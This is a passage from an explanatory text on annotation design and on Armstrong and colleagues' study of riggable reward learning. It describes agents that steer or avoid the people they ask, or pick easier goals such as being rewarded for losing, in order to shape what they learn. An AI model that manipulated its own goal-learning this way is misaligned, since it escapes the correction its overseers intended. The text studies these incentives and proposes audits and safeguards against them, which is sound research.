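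The order of questions does not always affect the answers. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated, in random order, how important different qualities of AI responses were to them. An item's position changed its rating by at most 1.4 points, and the overall effect was not significant.

An experiment in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) casts doubt on whether asking people to explain their answers is a good way to check them. Fifty people chose the better of two chatbot responses and then justified their choice. Four times per person, the justification page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant rejected a response that described Lucifer as a planet, then moments later praised it as "specific and accurate".

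If people can sincerely defend a choice they did not make, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that an answer reflects their view. The first choices were not necessarily arbitrary, though. The page did not show the other response for comparison, and some people's justifications still matched their original choice.

Some developers use language models in place of human annotators, which adds the choice of model to the other design choices. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models in 12 task designs. The share labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Among designs that did not ask for a confidence score, the results varied 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as people's results had varied across layouts. Yet most of the models gave nearly the same labels when the researchers repeated a design exactly. This consistency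 does not show that the labels are correct, just as agreement among twenty networks does not when they all classify by the digit.

### An agent that chooses whom to ask

In their inventors' tests, DivDis and ACE train first and ask afterwards, and a classifier gains nothing from being picked. An agent that learns its goal while pursuing it could gain from some answers, because they would give it an easier goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) works out when such an agent can benefit from influencing what it learns.

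In their example, a child who will become either a banker or a doctor asks one parent which to be, and the answer becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child with the banker goal gets 10 points and a child with the doctor goal gets 1. Whether the child can manipulate the process depends on what the parents would say.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
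|---|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | 50% | 50% | uninfluenceable |
| Independent answers, each career equally likely | 50% | 50% | unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | riggable |

A learning process is riggable if the agent's actions can change the expected result of learning. To state this exactly, let h be the full history of what the agent does and observes, and let P(R | h) be the probability that the process gives to reward function R after that history. The expected result is the average of

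Σ P(R | h) R

over all the histories that the agent's policy might produce. The process is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy. In the last row of the table, the child gets the banker goal by asking the mother and the doctor goal by asking the father, so the child is choosing a goal and not learning one.

A process is uninfluenceable if the result depends only on facts that the agent cannot change. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that

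P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. In the first row, the parents agree, so asking either one reveals what both think. The second row fails this test because the parents may disagree, and the goal then depends on whom the child asks as well as on what the parents think.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose to be rewarded for losing, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

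Riggable processes have a stranger problem. In the earlier example of parents who are certain to disagree, suppose that asking the mother carries a one-point penalty whichever goal the child ends up with.

| | Score by the banker goal | Score by the doctor goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | **9** | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | **1** |

Asking the father is better under either candidate reward, but a child who wants the highest final score will ask the mother. Asking her gives the child the banker goal and a score of 9, while asking the father gives the child the doctor goal and a score of 1.

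Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes this kind of sacrifice. They also prove that for every riggable process, the candidate reward functions could be replaced with others under which the best policy makes such a sacrifice. A riggable agent may therefore behave sensibly, but only because its rewards happen to have suitable values.

They also trained simple agents on a twelve-square grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents, each on a separate square. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent learned to avoid them and take the money. Until it asked, it treated the two goals as equally likely, so its expected score was 4.9. Under the doctor goal, it scored −0.1, while going straight for the stethoscope would have scored 0.9. A system that can predict the answer may therefore have a reason not to ask.

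### Keeping the agent out of the choice

A query procedure is unriggable only if nothing the agent does can change the expected result. The simplest way to ensure this is for people to fix the candidate readings, examples, wording, respondents and counting rule before the agent acts, and to prevent it from influencing the replies. In the example with a 60/40 split, an agent that benefits from the minority reading could seek out and ask someone who holds it, raising that reading's chance of selection from 40% to 100%. If people draw the respondent by a lottery that the agent cannot affect, the chance stays at 40%.

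An agent can still choose informative questions, provided it treats each answer as evidence about a fixed fact. Suppose its goal is whatever most people in a certain town would say. It gains nothing by asking someone it already knows to be in the minority, because it learns nothing new. The child, by contrast, could manipulate the process because one parent's answer settled the matter.

Armstrong and colleagues describe a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, using instructions about a reward written on paper in an envelope:

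- An agent that must maximise the reward somebody wrote an hour ago cannot influence it.
- An agent that must maximise the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour can write its own.
- An agent that must maximise the reward that people would have written if they had never turned it on gains nothing by writing its own.

On the grid, an agent's goal was set to whatever goal the mother would state if the agent went to her. So the agent no longer had a reason to avoid her, or to visit her when it already knew what she would say.

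Armstrong and colleagues expect that any process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. This protection would therefore require designers to get a great deal right in advance, including how to define "asking" and "parent", concepts that can splinter like any others. For example, if an agent sends someone a persuasive article the day before it asks a question, the designers' definition has to determine whether the reply still counts.

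The definition of an uninfluenceable process also assumes that there is a fact for the agent to discover. There may be no such fact if people make up their minds only when they are asked. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what it would mean for an AI system to serve people when it can change what they want. Each definition either can fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

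Unriggability also protects only against manipulation by the agent. The designers chose to make the mother's answer decisive, but they could have chosen the father's, and the process would have been just as uninfluenceable.

### What outsiders can check

The best reply to the worry about designers is that people can inspect their choices. A developer can publish the list of readings, the examples, the exact question, the way of recruiting respondents and the counting rule, so that others can change one element and see whether the outcome changes. Publishing these before collecting any answers would also stop the developer from trying several procedures and reporting the one with the most convenient result.

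Reiter and colleagues recommend such an audit for language models that label data. They say researchers should, at a minimum, compare two reasonable task designs on the same items with the same model, and report settings such as the prompt and the layout. The same approach would work with people. For HappyFaces, showing each respondent both kinds of conflicting image would be enough to reveal anyone whose interpretation was missing from the list.

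Anyone can read a question and object that it is slanted, even without access to the model. A network's inductive bias is harder to examine. Researchers can compare different networks, as Benoit and colleagues did, but they cannot predict from a network's design which concept it will learn.

The audit is necessary because the usual scores may not reveal a problem. When Wu reversed 10% of a reward model's training labels at random, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But an audit cannot cover every possible procedure, since three options for each of four design choices already give 81. Comparing two of them can show that the design matters, but not how far the results could vary.

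If an audit finds that the answer depends on the question, people can often choose the question based on the system's purpose. A company that wants to recognise emotions should ask whether the person in the picture looks happy, and a company that wants to extract text should ask what word appears in it. If two equally suitable wordings produce opposite majorities, the replies do not settle the case. The developer should report both results and keep both readings available, since picking one wording would hide the disagreement.
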